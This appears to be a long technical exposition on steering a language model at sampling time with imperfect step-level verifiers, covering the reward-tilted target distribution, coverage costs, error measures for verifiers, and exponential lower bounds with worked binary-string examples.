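# Steering a language model at sampling time with an imperfect step-level verifier: methods and provable guarantees

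## How a step-level verifier steers a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and randomly picks one according to those probabilities. Developers who want better answers usually retrain the model, but they can also leave it unchanged and spend more computation on each answer, by generating candidates, scoring them with a second program called a verifier, and using the scores to decide what to keep. The simplest such method, best-of-N, draws N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. A process verifier also scores unfinished answers, so a procedure can use its scores after each line of code or even each token.

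Most process verifiers are neural networks trained on examples, and they make mistakes. How much those mistakes affect the finished text depends on the procedure that uses the verifier's scores. The theory begins with a verifier that makes no errors, because that case defines what the procedures should compute and shows how much a good verifier can help.

### The target distribution

The base model, π_ref, is the unmodified language model. A step is one token or one block of tokens, such as a line of code or a sentence in a proof, and the horizon H is the number of steps in a full answer. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out: π_ref(y) is the probability that the base model produces the complete answer y. The final reward τ(y) is a non-negative score of that answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Together they define the target distribution

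π*(y) = π_ref(y) · τ(y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · τ(y) over all possible answers, which makes it the average reward of the base model. With a reward of 0 or 1, Z is the base model's success rate, and π* is the base model conditioned on success. Wrong answers disappear and correct ones keep their frequencies relative to each other. If the base model solves a problem by algebra twice as often as by geometry, so does π*.

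Much alignment training aims at a distribution of this form. After pre-training, developers typically adjust a model so that it earns a high reward r without moving far from the base model, and they put both aims into one objective:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the adjusted model π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two models agree. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away from the base model. To find the best π, let τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β). The definition of π* then rearranges to r(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). Putting this in place of r makes the π_ref terms cancel:

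J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. So the base model reweighted by exp(r/β) maximizes the training objective, and any other model scores lower by β · KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is measured from π*, while the penalty in the original objective is measured from π_ref. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the result as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, the reward is the evidence and π* is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to the trajectories of AI agents.

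Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, with r = 1 for a correct answer and r = 0 for a wrong one. At β = 0.5, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by e², about 7.4, and the target is correct 45 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the target is correct more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Wrong answers still have nonzero probability under this form of τ, since exp(0) = 1, but a small β makes them rare.

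Training adjusts the model's weights to approximate π*. Sampling from π* directly for each prompt would achieve the same goal without training the language model. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a sampler as a substitute for reinforcement learning, which it describes as costly and unstable. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "test-time alignment" for the general problem of producing an answer whose distribution is π* or close to it, given samples from π_ref and the ability to evaluate τ.

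### The value of a partial answer

Drawing from π* is hard because Z is a sum over every possible answer. In one experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues use Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, to write 32-token answers. There are more than 10^165 such answers. A sampler can't list them all, so it has to build an answer step by step, which requires the probability of each next step under the target.

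The true value V*(s) of a partial answer s is the expected final reward if the base model completes s without guidance. When the reward is 0 or 1, V*(s) is the probability that the completed answer is correct. The value of the empty answer is Z, and the value of a complete answer is its reward.

To see how V* gives the next step, start with the probability that an answer drawn from the target begins with s. This is the sum of π_ref(y) · τ(y) / Z over all answers y that begin with s. Every term in the sum contains the factor π_ref(s), the base model's probability of writing s, and what remains after taking it out is the average reward over completions of s. Hence

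π*(s) = π_ref(s) · V*(s) / Z.

Now let z be a possible next step and sz the partial answer that results from adding it. The target's probability of z given s is π*(sz)/π*(s). Z cancels, and

π*(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · V*(sz) / V*(s).

Steps that raise the expected reward become more likely than under the base model, and steps that lower it become less likely. The denominator V*(s) is the same for every candidate z, so a sampler can ignore it, multiply each base-model probability by V*(sz), and rescale the results to sum to 1. Stepwise reweighting, which Rohatgi and colleagues call action-level rejection sampling, chooses every step this way and never revises one. If the verifier returns V* exactly, the finished answer follows π* exactly, whatever the horizon.

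Other fields use the same function under other names. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls it the "optimal twist function", a term from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that grow many partial answers in parallel. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, β log V*(s) is the regularised value function. All of these are averages over what the base model would do next, whereas the value function of a game-playing program is the best result that a player could still reach from a position.

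### What it costs to reach the target

Total variation distance measures how far a procedure's output distribution is from the target distribution. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are disjoint. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are 0.1 apart.

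There is a way to reach distance 0 without a process verifier. Whole-answer rejection sampling draws a complete answer from the base model, accepts it with probability τ(y) divided by the largest possible τ, and starts again from nothing after a rejection. The accepted answers follow π* exactly. The price is the number of attempts, which on average equals the whole-answer coverage

C_seq = the largest value of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all complete answers y.

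With a reward of 0 or 1, this is one divided by the success rate, so a base model with a success rate of one in a thousand needs a thousand attempts on average to succeed.

No method that uses only the final reward can get by with fewer evaluations in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any algorithm that only samples and evaluates complete answers needs a number of evaluations proportional to C to come within distance 1/4 of the target on every problem with C_seq at most C. They take a base model that is uniform over binary strings of length H and give reward 1 to a random fraction 10/C of the strings, with β chosen so that C_seq is at most C. More than 90 per cent of the target's probability is then on those strings. An algorithm that evaluates fewer than C/40 strings has at most a one-in-four chance of finding one of them. If it finds none, it cannot distinguish this problem from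 one in which every reward is zero and the target is the base model itself. It therefore can't be accurate on both problems.

Stepwise reweighting pays a different price. If there are few possible steps, the sampler can query the verifier on each of them and compute the new probabilities outright, at a cost of H times the number of possible steps. If a step is a block of tokens, or a token from a vocabulary of 150,000, it can use rejection on the single step: propose z from the base model, accept it with probability proportional to V*(sz), and otherwise propose again. The number of proposals depends on the step-level coverage

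C_act = the largest value of π*(z | s)/π_ref(z | s) over all partial answers s and next steps z.

With an exact verifier, the sampler needs about C_act · H proposals in total, up to logarithmic factors. These factors come from the few extra draws it uses to estimate the right acceptance threshold, which isn't known in advance.

The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) for a complete answer is the product of the ratios at its H steps, so a factor of 2 at every step becomes 2^H over the whole answer. The stepwise sampler draws about 2 candidates per step, or about 2H in all, because a rejection discards one step and keeps everything before it.

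### A hundred letters and no c

Rohatgi and colleagues use a small example that makes these quantities easy to compute. The base model draws each letter independently from {a, b, c}, with probability 1/3 for each. An answer has reward 1 if it contains no c, and 0 otherwise. Answers here are 100 letters long.

A random answer avoids c with probability (2/3)^100, or about 2.5 × 10^-18, so whole-answer rejection sampling needs about 4 × 10^17 complete answers on average to find one that avoids c. At a billion answers per second, this would take about thirteen years.

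The true value of a partial answer is 0 if it already contains a c. If it has h letters and no c, its value is (2/3)^(100−h), the chance that the remaining letters also avoid c. At the first position, a and b therefore each have the value (2/3)^99, and c has the value 0. Only the ratios of these values matter, so the reweighted probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The same happens at every later position. Stepwise reweighting therefore produces each of the 2^100 valid answers with equal probability, as the target requires.

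A sampler that works by rejection proposes a letter from the base model and keeps it unless it is a c. On average, two in three proposals are kept, so each position takes 1.5 proposals and the whole answer takes about 150, with a standard deviation of less than 9. The difference appears in the two coverage coefficients, which are C_seq = (3/2)^100, about 4 × 10^17, and C_act = 1.5.

Step size also affects how many letters the sampler generates. Suppose it consults the verifier only after every ten letters. A block of ten avoids c with probability (2/3)^10, so each block takes about 58 attempts, and the full answer takes nearly 5,800 letters instead of 150. With one block of a hundred letters, the procedure is the same as whole-answer rejection. Shorter steps waste fewer letters, but they need a verifier whose scores are reliable on very short fragments.

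### Verifiers that only answer yes or no

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study a simpler verifier and an easier task. Their task is to produce one string that satisfies a constraint and has non-zero probability under the base model. Their verifier returns 1 if some continuation of a partial answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if none does. They measure efficiency mainly by the number of calls to the base model.

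Botta and colleagues first show that the task can be intractable without a verifier, for two reasons. One is lack of information. In their construction, a valid answer is a binary string of length H with an even number of ones. The base model contains a hidden string of H−1 bits. It generates the first H−1 bits by fair coin flips, then picks the last bit to make the total number of ones odd, unless the first H−1 bits match the hidden string, in which case it makes the total even. Only one valid answer therefore has non-zero probability, and no call to the model reveals anything about it until an algorithm queries the hidden string itself. They state a lower bound of 2^(H−1) expected calls. A search through the candidates in random order would find the hidden string halfway through on average, so the bound should be about half that, but it still grows exponentially with H.

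The other reason is computational. Here the base model gives every binary string positive probability and contains no hidden information, but the constraint encodes the knapsack problem: each bit specifies whether to include a particular weight, and the chosen weights must add up to a given total. Checking a finished answer only requires addition, but producing one is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also efficiently solve a large class of problems for which no efficient method is known.

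An exact verifier removes the second difficulty. The sampler tries the possible next bits, keeps one that the verifier accepts, and never reaches a dead end, so 2H verifier queries are enough. Botta and colleagues give a simple example in which the base model is uniform over binary strings and the all-zeros string is the only valid answer. Whole-answer rejection takes 2^H · H expected calls to the model, while rejecting one bit at a time takes 2H. For H = 100, that is about 10^32 calls compared with 200.

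In the parity construction, the yes/no verifier doesn't help find the hidden string. It is defined without reference to the base model, so it accepts any partial answer that some string could complete, including strings the model never writes. Every binary string shorter than H has a completion with an even number of ones, so the verifier accepts all of them. The true value V* averages over the base model's own completions, so it is positive along the hidden string and zero as soon as a partial answer leaves it. A stepwise sampler using V* would find the answer in about 2H proposals. The benefit of a verifier therefore depends on its scores reflecting what the base model can write.

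### One good answer or the right distribution

Botta and colleagues point out that finding one valid answer is easier than sampling from the target distribution, and they show that a perfect yes/no verifier can solve the first task but fail at the second. In their example, the base model is uniform over binary strings, and a valid string must contain at least one 0. With three bits, seven strings are valid, and the target gives each a probability of 1/7.

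Rejecting one bit at a time with the yes/no verifier produces a different distribution. The verifier accepts any first and second bit, because a 0 could still follow. After 11, it rejects a 1, so the last bit must be 0. The string 110 therefore appears with probability 1/4 and the six others with probability 1/8 each. Every output is valid, but the total variation distance from the target is 3/28, or about 0.11.

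Reweighting by the true value V* corrects the imbalance, starting at the first bit. A string that starts with 0 is certain to be valid, so V*(0) = 1, while V*(1) = 3/4. Reweighting gives the first bit the probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, which match the four valid strings that start with 0 and the three that start with 1. After a 1, the values 1 and 1/2 give the second bit the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The string 110 then has probability 3/7 · 1/3 = 1/7, which is correct for one of seven equally likely valid strings. A sampler needs the probability that each partial answer will succeed, and a yes or no doesn't provide it. A yes or no was enough in the hundred-letter example because all partial answers of the same length without a c have the same value.

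This example is an exception to the remark by Rohatgi and colleagues that step-level coverage never exceeds whole-answer coverage. C_seq is 8/7 because seven of the eight strings are valid, but C_act is 2 because, after 11, the target gives the bit 0 twice the base model's probability. C_act is a maximum over all partial answers, including rare ones that seldom affect a whole-answer sampler. Stepwise reweighting may therefore save nothing on easy problems, though it can save an exponential factor on hard ones.

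Which task matters depends on the use. Someone who wants a proof of a theorem or a working program needs one good answer and may not care how the sampler chose it. Someone who wants varied test cases for a program also needs the right distribution, because a sampler that returns the same valid case each time is of little use. Sampling from π* keeps the variety of the base model, and with a reward of 0 or 1 it also solves the search problem, since every draw is correct. With graded rewards, it may not solve the search problem, because a draw from π* tends to have a high reward but not necessarily the highest. Rohatgi and colleagues choose the sampling version partly because alignment training has the same goal, and partly because experiments by others suggest that sampling works better with imperfect verifiers than searching only for the top score.

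### Exact values are rarely available

The discussion so far assumes that the verifier returns V* exactly. A formula gives V* in the three-letter example, but for most problems of interest, computing it is itself intractable, as Rohatgi and colleagues stress. In the knapsack construction, an exact verifier makes generation easy by doing the hard computation itself. A yes/no verifier would have to decide whether the remaining weights can still make up the total, which is another knapsack problem, and computing V* under a uniform base model would require counting the ways they can.

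The obvious alternative is to estimate V* by simulation, where the base model completes a partial answer many times and the average reward is the estimate. Li and colleagues estimate a quantity of this kind during generation, with a proven rate of convergence. Such estimates work well when success is common. But at the start of the hundred-letter problem, the model would need about 4 × 10^17 completions to get one with a nonzero reward, the same number that whole-answer rejection needs.

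Practical systems therefore use an approximation, V̂, which their designers either write by hand as a rule of thumb for progress or fit to completed samples from the base model. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how close a sampler can come to π* with a given number of calls to this approximate verifier. The next-step identity is not enough to determine this, because it holds for V* and gives no guarantee when V̂ is used instead.

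## Which kinds of verifier error can be tolerated

Whether a sampler can work with an approximate verifier V̂ depends on how the verifier's scores differ from the true values V*. A verifier can be accurate to fifteen decimal places by one measure of error and still give the sampler no useful information, so a guarantee is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

The hundred-letter problem is convenient for comparing the measures because its true values are known. The value is (2/3)^(100−h) after h letters without a c, and 0 after any c. Rohatgi and colleagues add a verifier that is right except when the last letter is an a, when its score is too high by a factor of 1+ε_V. Below, "the a-biased verifier" means this verifier with a factor of 1.1 and exact rewards for finished answers.

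### A factor that holds everywhere

Uniform error is the strictest measure. It requires

1/(1+ε_V) ≤ V̂(s)/V*(s) ≤ 1+ε_V for every partial answer s.

The a-biased verifier satisfies this with ε_V = 0.1. The bound is on a ratio because samplers choose between continuations by comparing their scores. An error of 0.001 is negligible in a value near 1 but enormous in a value near 10^-18.

The condition is hard to meet because it applies to every partial answer, including those no sampler would ever visit. It also requires V̂ to be exactly zero wherever V* is zero. A neural network that gives a score of 10^-9 to a string containing a c violates the bound for every ε_V, however large. Rewards of the form exp(r/β) avoid this problem because they make all values positive, but the network must still be accurate to within the factor everywhere. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers trained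 by standard methods may not satisfy such a worst-case bound.

Under this condition, backtracking reaches the target distribution in time polynomial in H for any fixed ε_V, even one well above 1, provided the final reward is exact.

### Averages over the target

Average-case error relaxes "every partial answer" to an average over the partial answers that the target produces. For each length h, let s be the first h steps of an answer drawn from π*. The condition is

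E_π*[V̂(s)/V*(s)] ≤ 1+ε_V and E_π*[V*(s)/V̂(s)] ≤ 1+ε_V.

The average of V̂/V* is large when the verifier overestimates, and the average of V*/V̂ is large when it underestimates. Half of the target's partial answers end in a, so the averages for the a-biased verifier are 1.05 and about 0.955. ε_V = 0.05 is therefore enough. A uniform bound implies the average-case bound with the same ε_V.

The overestimation average has a second form. Since π*(s) = π_ref(s) · V*(s)/Z, the true value cancels:

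E_π*[V̂(s)/V*(s)] = E_π_ref[V̂(s)]/Z.

This is the verifier's mean score over the base model's partial answers, divided by what that mean should be.

The two forms differ when some values are zero, and then only the second makes sense as a condition. Suppose that the base model is uniform over binary strings of length H, that one string has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, and that a verifier gives every partial answer of length h the score 2^(h−H). This score is correct on every partial answer that the target can produce, so both averages over the target equal 1, even though the scores don't help identify the rewarded string. The second form also counts partial answers that cannot lead to the reward. It equals 2^h, so the condition fails, as it should.

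The condition is more demanding than it may seem, because the average includes dead ends. Suppose a verifier for the hundred-letter problem is exact on strings without a c and scores each string with a c at a small fraction δ of the score of a c-free string of the same length. A 50-letter draft from the base model is about 6 × 10^8 times as likely to contain a c as not. The overestimation average is therefore about 1 + 6 × 10^8 · δ, and δ has to be around one in a billion for ε_V to be below 1.

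### Distances between intermediate distributions

Golowich and colleagues express verifier error as a distance between distributions. For each length h, let π*_h be the target's distribution over the first h steps, which is proportional to π_ref · V*, and let π̂_h be the distribution proportional to π_ref · V̂. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence between them is

χ²(π*_h ‖ π̂_h) = E_π*[π*_h(s)/π̂_h(s)] − 1.

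It is 0 when the distributions agree and large when π̂_h gives very little probability to something the target produces often enough to matter.

The ratio inside the average equals V*(s)/V̂(s) multiplied by E_π_ref[V̂]/Z, and the second factor is the overestimation average from above. Hence

1 + χ²(π*_h ‖ π̂_h) = E_π*[V̂/V*] · E_π*[V*/V̂].

An average-case bound therefore gives a χ² divergence of at most (1+ε_V)² − 1. For the a-biased verifier, the product is 1.0023 and the divergence is 0.0023.

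The reverse holds once the scores are rescaled. If all scores at length h are a thousand times too high, the average-case condition fails badly, but π̂_h and the divergence don't change. Dividing the scores at each length by the right constant makes the overestimation average 1 and the underestimation average 1 + χ². Particle filtering doesn't need this rescaling, because it normalizes its weights among partial answers of the same length and a common factor cancels. But backtracking compares a partial answer with others one step longer, so a factor that changes with length affects its moves.

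Rare but extreme errors can make the χ² divergence huge even when they barely affect the sampler's output. Suppose a second verifier for the hundred-letter problem is exact except on the string of fifty a's, to which it gives 10^-30 of the correct score. The target starts with fifty a's with probability 2^-50, or about 9 × 10^-16. The underestimation average at that length is therefore about 10^30 · 9 × 10^-16, or 9 × 10^14, and the divergence is equally large. But a sampler with this verifier would miss only about one string in 10^15 and produce the others almost correctly.

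Golowich and colleagues handle such cases with a tail version of the measure,

Cov_M(π*_h ‖ π̂_h) = the probability, for s drawn from π*_h, that π*_h(s)/π̂_h(s) ≥ M.

For the verifier that nearly rejects fifty a's, the tail probability Cov_M is 9 × 10^-16 at M = 2. Markov's inequality gives Cov_M ≤ (1 + χ²)/M, so a small divergence implies a small tail when M is large, but the tail can also be arbitrarily small when the divergence is infinite. When rare errors are ignored, their probability enters the final error directly. The particle-filtering guarantee that uses this measure sums the tail probabilities over all lengths, and for a fixed M, more particles don't reduce that sum.

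### One-step error

All the measures so far compare V̂ with V*, which is usually unknown. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, compare the verifier with itself. The true value of a partial answer is the average of the true values one step later, and one-step error is the extent to which V̂ departs from this rule:

1/(1+ε) ≤ V̂(s) / E_z∼π_ref[V̂(sz)] ≤ 1+ε for every partial answer s.

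It is also called Bellman error, after the dynamic programming equation that expresses the same rule. A developer can estimate it for a single partial answer by sampling next steps from the base model and scoring them, without completing any answer.

For a partial answer without a c, the a-biased verifier's average score one step later is 1.05 times the correct value, because half of the remaining valid letters are a's. The current score is either correct or 1.1 times the correct value, so the two are mismatched by a factor of at most 1.05. Before the last letter, the exact reward replaces the biased score on the next step, so the mismatch can reach 1.1 and the one-step error is 0.1.

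Zhu and Lu combine this with the assumption that the score changes by at most a factor of L between consecutive steps, in either direction. No score can then be zero, including the reward of a finished answer. A task that gives wrong answers a reward of 0 fits their setting only if that reward is replaced with a small positive one.

A bound on uniform error implies a bound on one-step error, and vice versa, but the bound on uniform error can be much looser. If the uniform error is 1+ε_V, then V̂(s) is at most (1+ε_V) · V*(s). Since V*(s) is the average of V*(sz), and each V*(sz) is at most (1+ε_V) · V̂(sz), V̂(s) is at most (1+ε_V)² times the average of V̂(sz). The same argument with the inequalities reversed bounds the error in the other direction. Going from one-step to uniform error means applying the one-step bound repeatedly until the answer is complete and V̂ equals the reward. Each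 step adds a factor of up to 1+ε, so the uniform error may be as large as (1+ε)^H for an answer of H steps. Over 100 steps, a one-step error of 0.1 can compound to 1.1^100, about 14,000, while a one-step error of 0.01 keeps the factor below e, about 2.7.

The values for both example verifiers, taking the largest over all lengths, are as follows.

| Measure | 10 per cent too high after an a | Fifty a's scored 10^30 times too low |
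|---|---|---|
| Uniform error, ε_V | 0.1 | 10^30 |
| Average-case error, ε_V | 0.05 | 9 × 10^14 |
| χ² divergence | 0.0023 | 9 × 10^14 |
| Tail at M = 2 | 0 | 9 × 10^-16 |
| One-step error, ε | 0.1 | 10^30 |

A bound on uniform error implies a bound on average-case error, which bounds the χ² divergence, which bounds the tail. One-step error is not part of this chain because it differs from the other measures by a factor of (1+ε)^H.

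### Accuracy on the base model's own drafts

Developers usually train a verifier on answers sampled from the base model, π_ref, and statistical learning theory then guarantees accuracy on average over such answers. But Rohatgi and colleagues show by a construction that the average-case condition can't use π_ref in place of π* unless the error is exponentially small.

In this example, the base model is uniform over binary strings of length H, and the problem contains a hidden string g of H/2 bits. For H = 100, an answer has a positive reward only if it begins with fifty zeros. Each of the 2^50 such answers has a reward of 2^-50, so these rewards add up to 1. The answer that continues with g has an additional reward of 1, which gives it about half of the target's probability.

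The verifier is exact for the first fifty bits. After that, it returns 2^-50 for every partial answer that begins with fifty zeros, whether or not the later bits agree with g. This score is wrong only along the hidden string, where the true value after h bits is (1 + 2^(h−50)) times the score. The base model reaches that partial answer with probability 2^-h, so the error adds only 2^-50 to the average of V*/V̂ under the base model. ε_V, which is measured under the base model, is therefore about 9 × 10^-16 at every length beyond fifty, but the average of V*/V̂ under the target is about 6 × 10^14 at full length.

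Since the scores are the same for every g, a sampler that relies on them produces the same distribution of answers whatever g is. For at least one g, it outputs the right answer with probability at most 2^-50, however much computation it uses, although the target does so half the time. If the sampler could also see the exact reward of finished answers, it could still only test the 2^50 candidates for g one at a time.

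The underlying problem is that the first half of the answer causes a distribution shift. Answers from the target distribution always begin with fifty zeros, but the base model's answers almost never do. A training set of a billion base-model answers would have about a one-in-a-million chance of containing even one that begins this way, and these are the answers on which the verifier has to be accurate.

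### Additive error

Verifiers fitted to rewards by least squares have a related difficulty. Their guarantee is a bound on the difference |V̂(s) − V*(s)|. Such a bound can't mean much without a scale, because halving all rewards and scores halves the difference but leaves the sampling problem unchanged.

Rewards of 0 or 1 have a natural scale, but the condition still fails for them. In a counterexample by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model is again uniform over binary strings of length H, and a single hidden string g has reward 1. The true value of the first h bits of g is 2^(h−H), and all other partial answers have value 0. The verifier returns 0 for every partial answer up to length H/2 and the exact value after that. Its largest error is 2^(−H/2), which is below 10^-15 for H = 100.

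This verifier returns only zeros until the sampler happens to query a string that begins with the first 51 bits of g. There are 2^51 candidates for those bits, so the search takes an exponential number of queries. The verifier's error of 2^-50 is small in absolute terms, but it is 2^50 times the base model's success rate Z, which is 2^-100.

The natural repair is to measure the error in units of the success rate:

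|V̂(s) − V*(s)| ≤ ε_V · Z for every partial answer s.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is enough if Z is known. The sampler adds ε_V · Z to every score. The new scores are never below the true values, so the average of V*/V̂ is at most 1. They exceed the true values by at most 2ε_V · Z, so the mean score over the base model's drafts is at most (1 + 2ε_V) · Z, and the average of V̂/V* is at most 1 + 2ε_V. The adjusted verifier therefore meets the average-case condition with 2ε_V in place of ε_V, and the guarantees for that condition apply.

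This condition is stricter for some prompts than for others. If the base model succeeds 10 per cent of the time and ε_V = 0.1, every score must be within 0.01 of the true value, which is strict but imaginable. In the hundred-letter problem, the base model's chance of success, Z, is about 2.5 × 10^-18. After 99 letters without a c, the true value is 2/3, and the score would have to be right to eighteen decimal places. The condition is easiest to satisfy on prompts where the base model often succeeds, but whole-answer rejection already needs few attempts on those prompts.

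Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether the condition suffices when Z is unknown, and whether a bound on the average over the base model's drafts could replace the bound on every partial answer. With only an average bound, the argument for the average of V̂/V* would still work, since it uses only the mean score over those drafts, but the argument for V*/V̂ would fail because it requires the adjusted score to be at least the true value on every partial answer the target distribution can produce. A further open question is which values of ε_V would allow a sampler to improve on stepwise reweighting under such a condition.

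### Squared error on the logarithm

Taking logarithms turns a multiplicative error into a difference. In the KL-regularised setting, this means measuring the mean squared error of the regularised value β log V*(s), which avoids the problem of scale. Measuring that error under the target as well as the base model addresses the shift in distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that even a small mean squared error under both distributions is not enough, and neither is a small mean of any higher fixed power of the error.

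In their construction for the squared error with H = 100, the base model sets the first bit to 0 with probability 10^-8 and chooses the other 99 by fair coin flips. The target sets the first bit to 0 half the time. After a 1, it continues with coin flips like the base model. After a 0, it follows a hidden string g, departing from it at each bit with probability 10^-8. The rewards are chosen to produce this target and lie between 0 and 1 when β is of order 1/(H log H).

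If the first bit is 1, the verifier is exact. If it is 0, the verifier gives every partial answer the correct score for the corresponding part of g, so all continuations look equally good. The logarithm of the score is then too high by about 18 for each bit that differs from g.

This error rarely appears in either average. The first bit is almost never 0 under the base model. It is often 0 under the target, but the remaining bits then almost always agree with g, where the score is correct. The mean squared error of log V̂ stays below 0.01 under both distributions. Yet the scores contain no information about g, and the target gives nearly half its probability to the single string formed by 0 followed by g. For some g, any algorithm given only the base model and these scores outputs that string with probability at most 2^-99.

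The average-case condition rules this verifier out because it averages the ratio V̂/V* itself. A departure from g at one bit has probability 10^-8 but multiplies the ratio by almost 10^8, so it contributes almost as much to the average as agreement does. Over 99 bits, the overestimation average grows to about 2^98. The squared logarithm of 10^8 is only about 340, so a departure this rare would add very little to an average of squared logarithms.

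The theorem assumes that the algorithm can't see the exact reward of a finished answer. With the exact reward, it could in principle recognise the hidden string, but Rohatgi and colleagues expect, without proving it, that finding the string would still take too many queries. They also point out that for single-step answers, earlier work achieves good results assuming only a small mean squared error under the base model. The impossibility for longer answers arises because an early step can lead the sampler into a region where a small average error doesn't guarantee that the verifier is accurate.

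### Two exponential lower bounds

Zhu and Lu use lower bounds to show how small the one-step error must be for any of a broad range of samplers to be efficient. Each sampler may draw next steps from the base model and query the verifier at any partial answer. It must have explored the path to the answer it returns, and its running time is at least the number of partial answers it visits. Its output distribution must be within total variation distance 1/3 of the target on every instance in the problem class.

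Their first bound puts no limit on one-step error and assumes only that scores change by at most a factor of L per step. In the worst case, this is like having no verifier until late in the answer. In one such case, the base model picks each step uniformly from L options, and the problem has a hidden opening u that takes up the first two thirds of the answer. All scores are 1 during the opening. In the final third, each step multiplies the score by L if the answer began with u and divides it by L otherwise.

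A random answer begins with u with probability L^(−2H/3), but an answer that does has L^(2H/3) times the final reward of one that doesn't. The target therefore gives a little more than half its probability to answers that begin with u. To be within 1/3 of the target, a sampler must produce such answers more than one time in six. The scores don't distinguish u from other openings until the sampler has already chosen it, so the sampler has to try at least a sixth of all L^(2H/3) openings. With two options per step and 99 steps, a sixth is about 10^19 openings.

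The second bound, a corollary in Zhu and Lu, also assumes that the one-step error is at most ε, where ε ≤ L − 1. The running time must then be at least proportional to (1+ε)^(2H/3). The proof repeats the construction with 1+ε in place of L. After the opening, the scores rise or fall by a factor of 1+ε per step, so each score differs from the average of the next step's scores by exactly that factor.

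As written, the proof also gives the base model 1+ε options per step, which is only possible if ε is a whole number. To cover the cases of practical interest, where ε is below 1, the construction can instead use two options per step and a shorter hidden opening of k bits. The target gives at least half its probability to the right opening as long as 2^k is at most (1+ε)^(2(H−k)). For ε = 0.1 and H = 100, an opening of 21 bits meets this condition, since 2^21 is about 2.1 million and 1.1^158 is about 3.5 million. By the same counting argument, a sampler must try at least 350,000 openings. The corollary's expression, 1.1^(200/3), is only about 575, so for small ε the modified construction also gives a stronger bound.

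For a one-step error ε of order 1/H, (1+ε)^(2H/3) stays below a constant, so the lower bound does not rule out efficient sampling. Zhu and Lu describe this as the regime where a verifier reduces the computation from exponential to polynomial. They prove matching upper bounds of the form (1+ε)^(cH), with c constant, for particle filtering and for a method that accepts or rejects whole drafts. A slightly larger error of (log H)/H is also tolerable, because (1+ε)^H is then roughly H, which is still polynomial.

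### Why a constant uniform factor is still enough

These lower bounds seem to conflict with the polynomial guarantees for a constant uniform error. A verifier that may be wrong by a factor of 2 everywhere can have a one-step mismatch of up to 4 at any horizon, and by the corollary, a constant one-step error can force exponential time.

The conflict disappears because the verifiers in the hard problems have a large uniform error. In the 100-step example with ε = 0.1, every 21-bit opening scores 1, but the true value of the right opening is 1.1^79, about 1,860, because each of the 79 remaining steps raises the score by 10 per cent. The uniform error is therefore at least this large, and it grows exponentially with H. The corollary requires a sampler to handle every verifier with the given one-step error, including those whose errors all point in the same direction along a branch. Bounding the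 uniform error by a constant factor excludes exactly these verifiers.

If the one-step error is at most 1/H, the uniform factor is at most e. If the uniform factor is at most e, the one-step factor is at most e², about 7.4. Each condition is therefore weaker than the one before it. Efficient samplers exist under the first two, with the usual assumptions on coverage, but the hard problems also satisfy the third. In an appendix, Zhu and Lu prove a polynomial bound for particle filtering when the uniform factor, which they call global Bellman error, is constant.

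A second example from Rohatgi and colleagues shows how large a harmless one-step error can be. The base model flips fair coins, and the final reward is e raised to the number of ones. The verifier's score for a partial answer is the true value from before the latest flip. Each flip multiplies the true value by about 1.46 or 0.54, so the verifier's one-step error is a factor of at most 1.86. Compounded over 100 steps, that factor would give about 10^27, but the uniform error stays at 1.86 because the verifier's score includes each flip one step later.

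The lower bound limits what a measured one-step error can guarantee, but a verifier with an error of 0.1 at every step may still be usable. To find out, a developer would need to know whether the errors along an answer cancel or reinforce each other, which requires at least some estimates of the true value over many steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that even with a constant uniform error factor, particle filters that choose drafts without looking ahead need a number of particles that grows with the horizon, though their lower bound grows more slowly than the logarithm of the horizon.

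## Reweighting one step at a time, and how errors build up

Stepwise reweighting with an approximate verifier V̂ appends each next step z to the partial answer s with probability proportional to π_ref(z | s) · V̂(sz). Because it never deletes a step, small errors at individual steps can add up to a large error in the finished answer.

### What a step costs

When steps are tokens, the sampler could score every token in the vocabulary. For a 32-token answer and a vocabulary of 150,000, that would take 4.8 million verifier calls, so practical versions score only a few candidates. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, score the base model's ten most likely tokens and give the rest probability zero. Each generated token then requires one pass through the base model and ten through the verifier. With Llama-2-7B as the base model and a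 verifier about a twentieth of its size, they estimate that scoring adds 0.47 times the base model's own computation. With the much smaller GPT2-large as the base model, it adds 4.3 times. Drawing ten full answers and keeping the best adds 9 times the base model's computation in either case.

When steps are blocks of tokens, the sampler uses rejection. Rohatgi and colleagues' version first draws a batch of blocks from the base model to estimate their average score. It then draws more blocks and accepts each with probability V̂(sz)/(M · average), capped at 1, with threshold M = 4 · C_act · (1+ε_V)². If it accepts none within its budget, it returns an unweighted draw. In total it draws about C_act · (1+ε_V)² · H blocks, up to logarithmic factors, so an inaccurate verifier also makes sampling slower.

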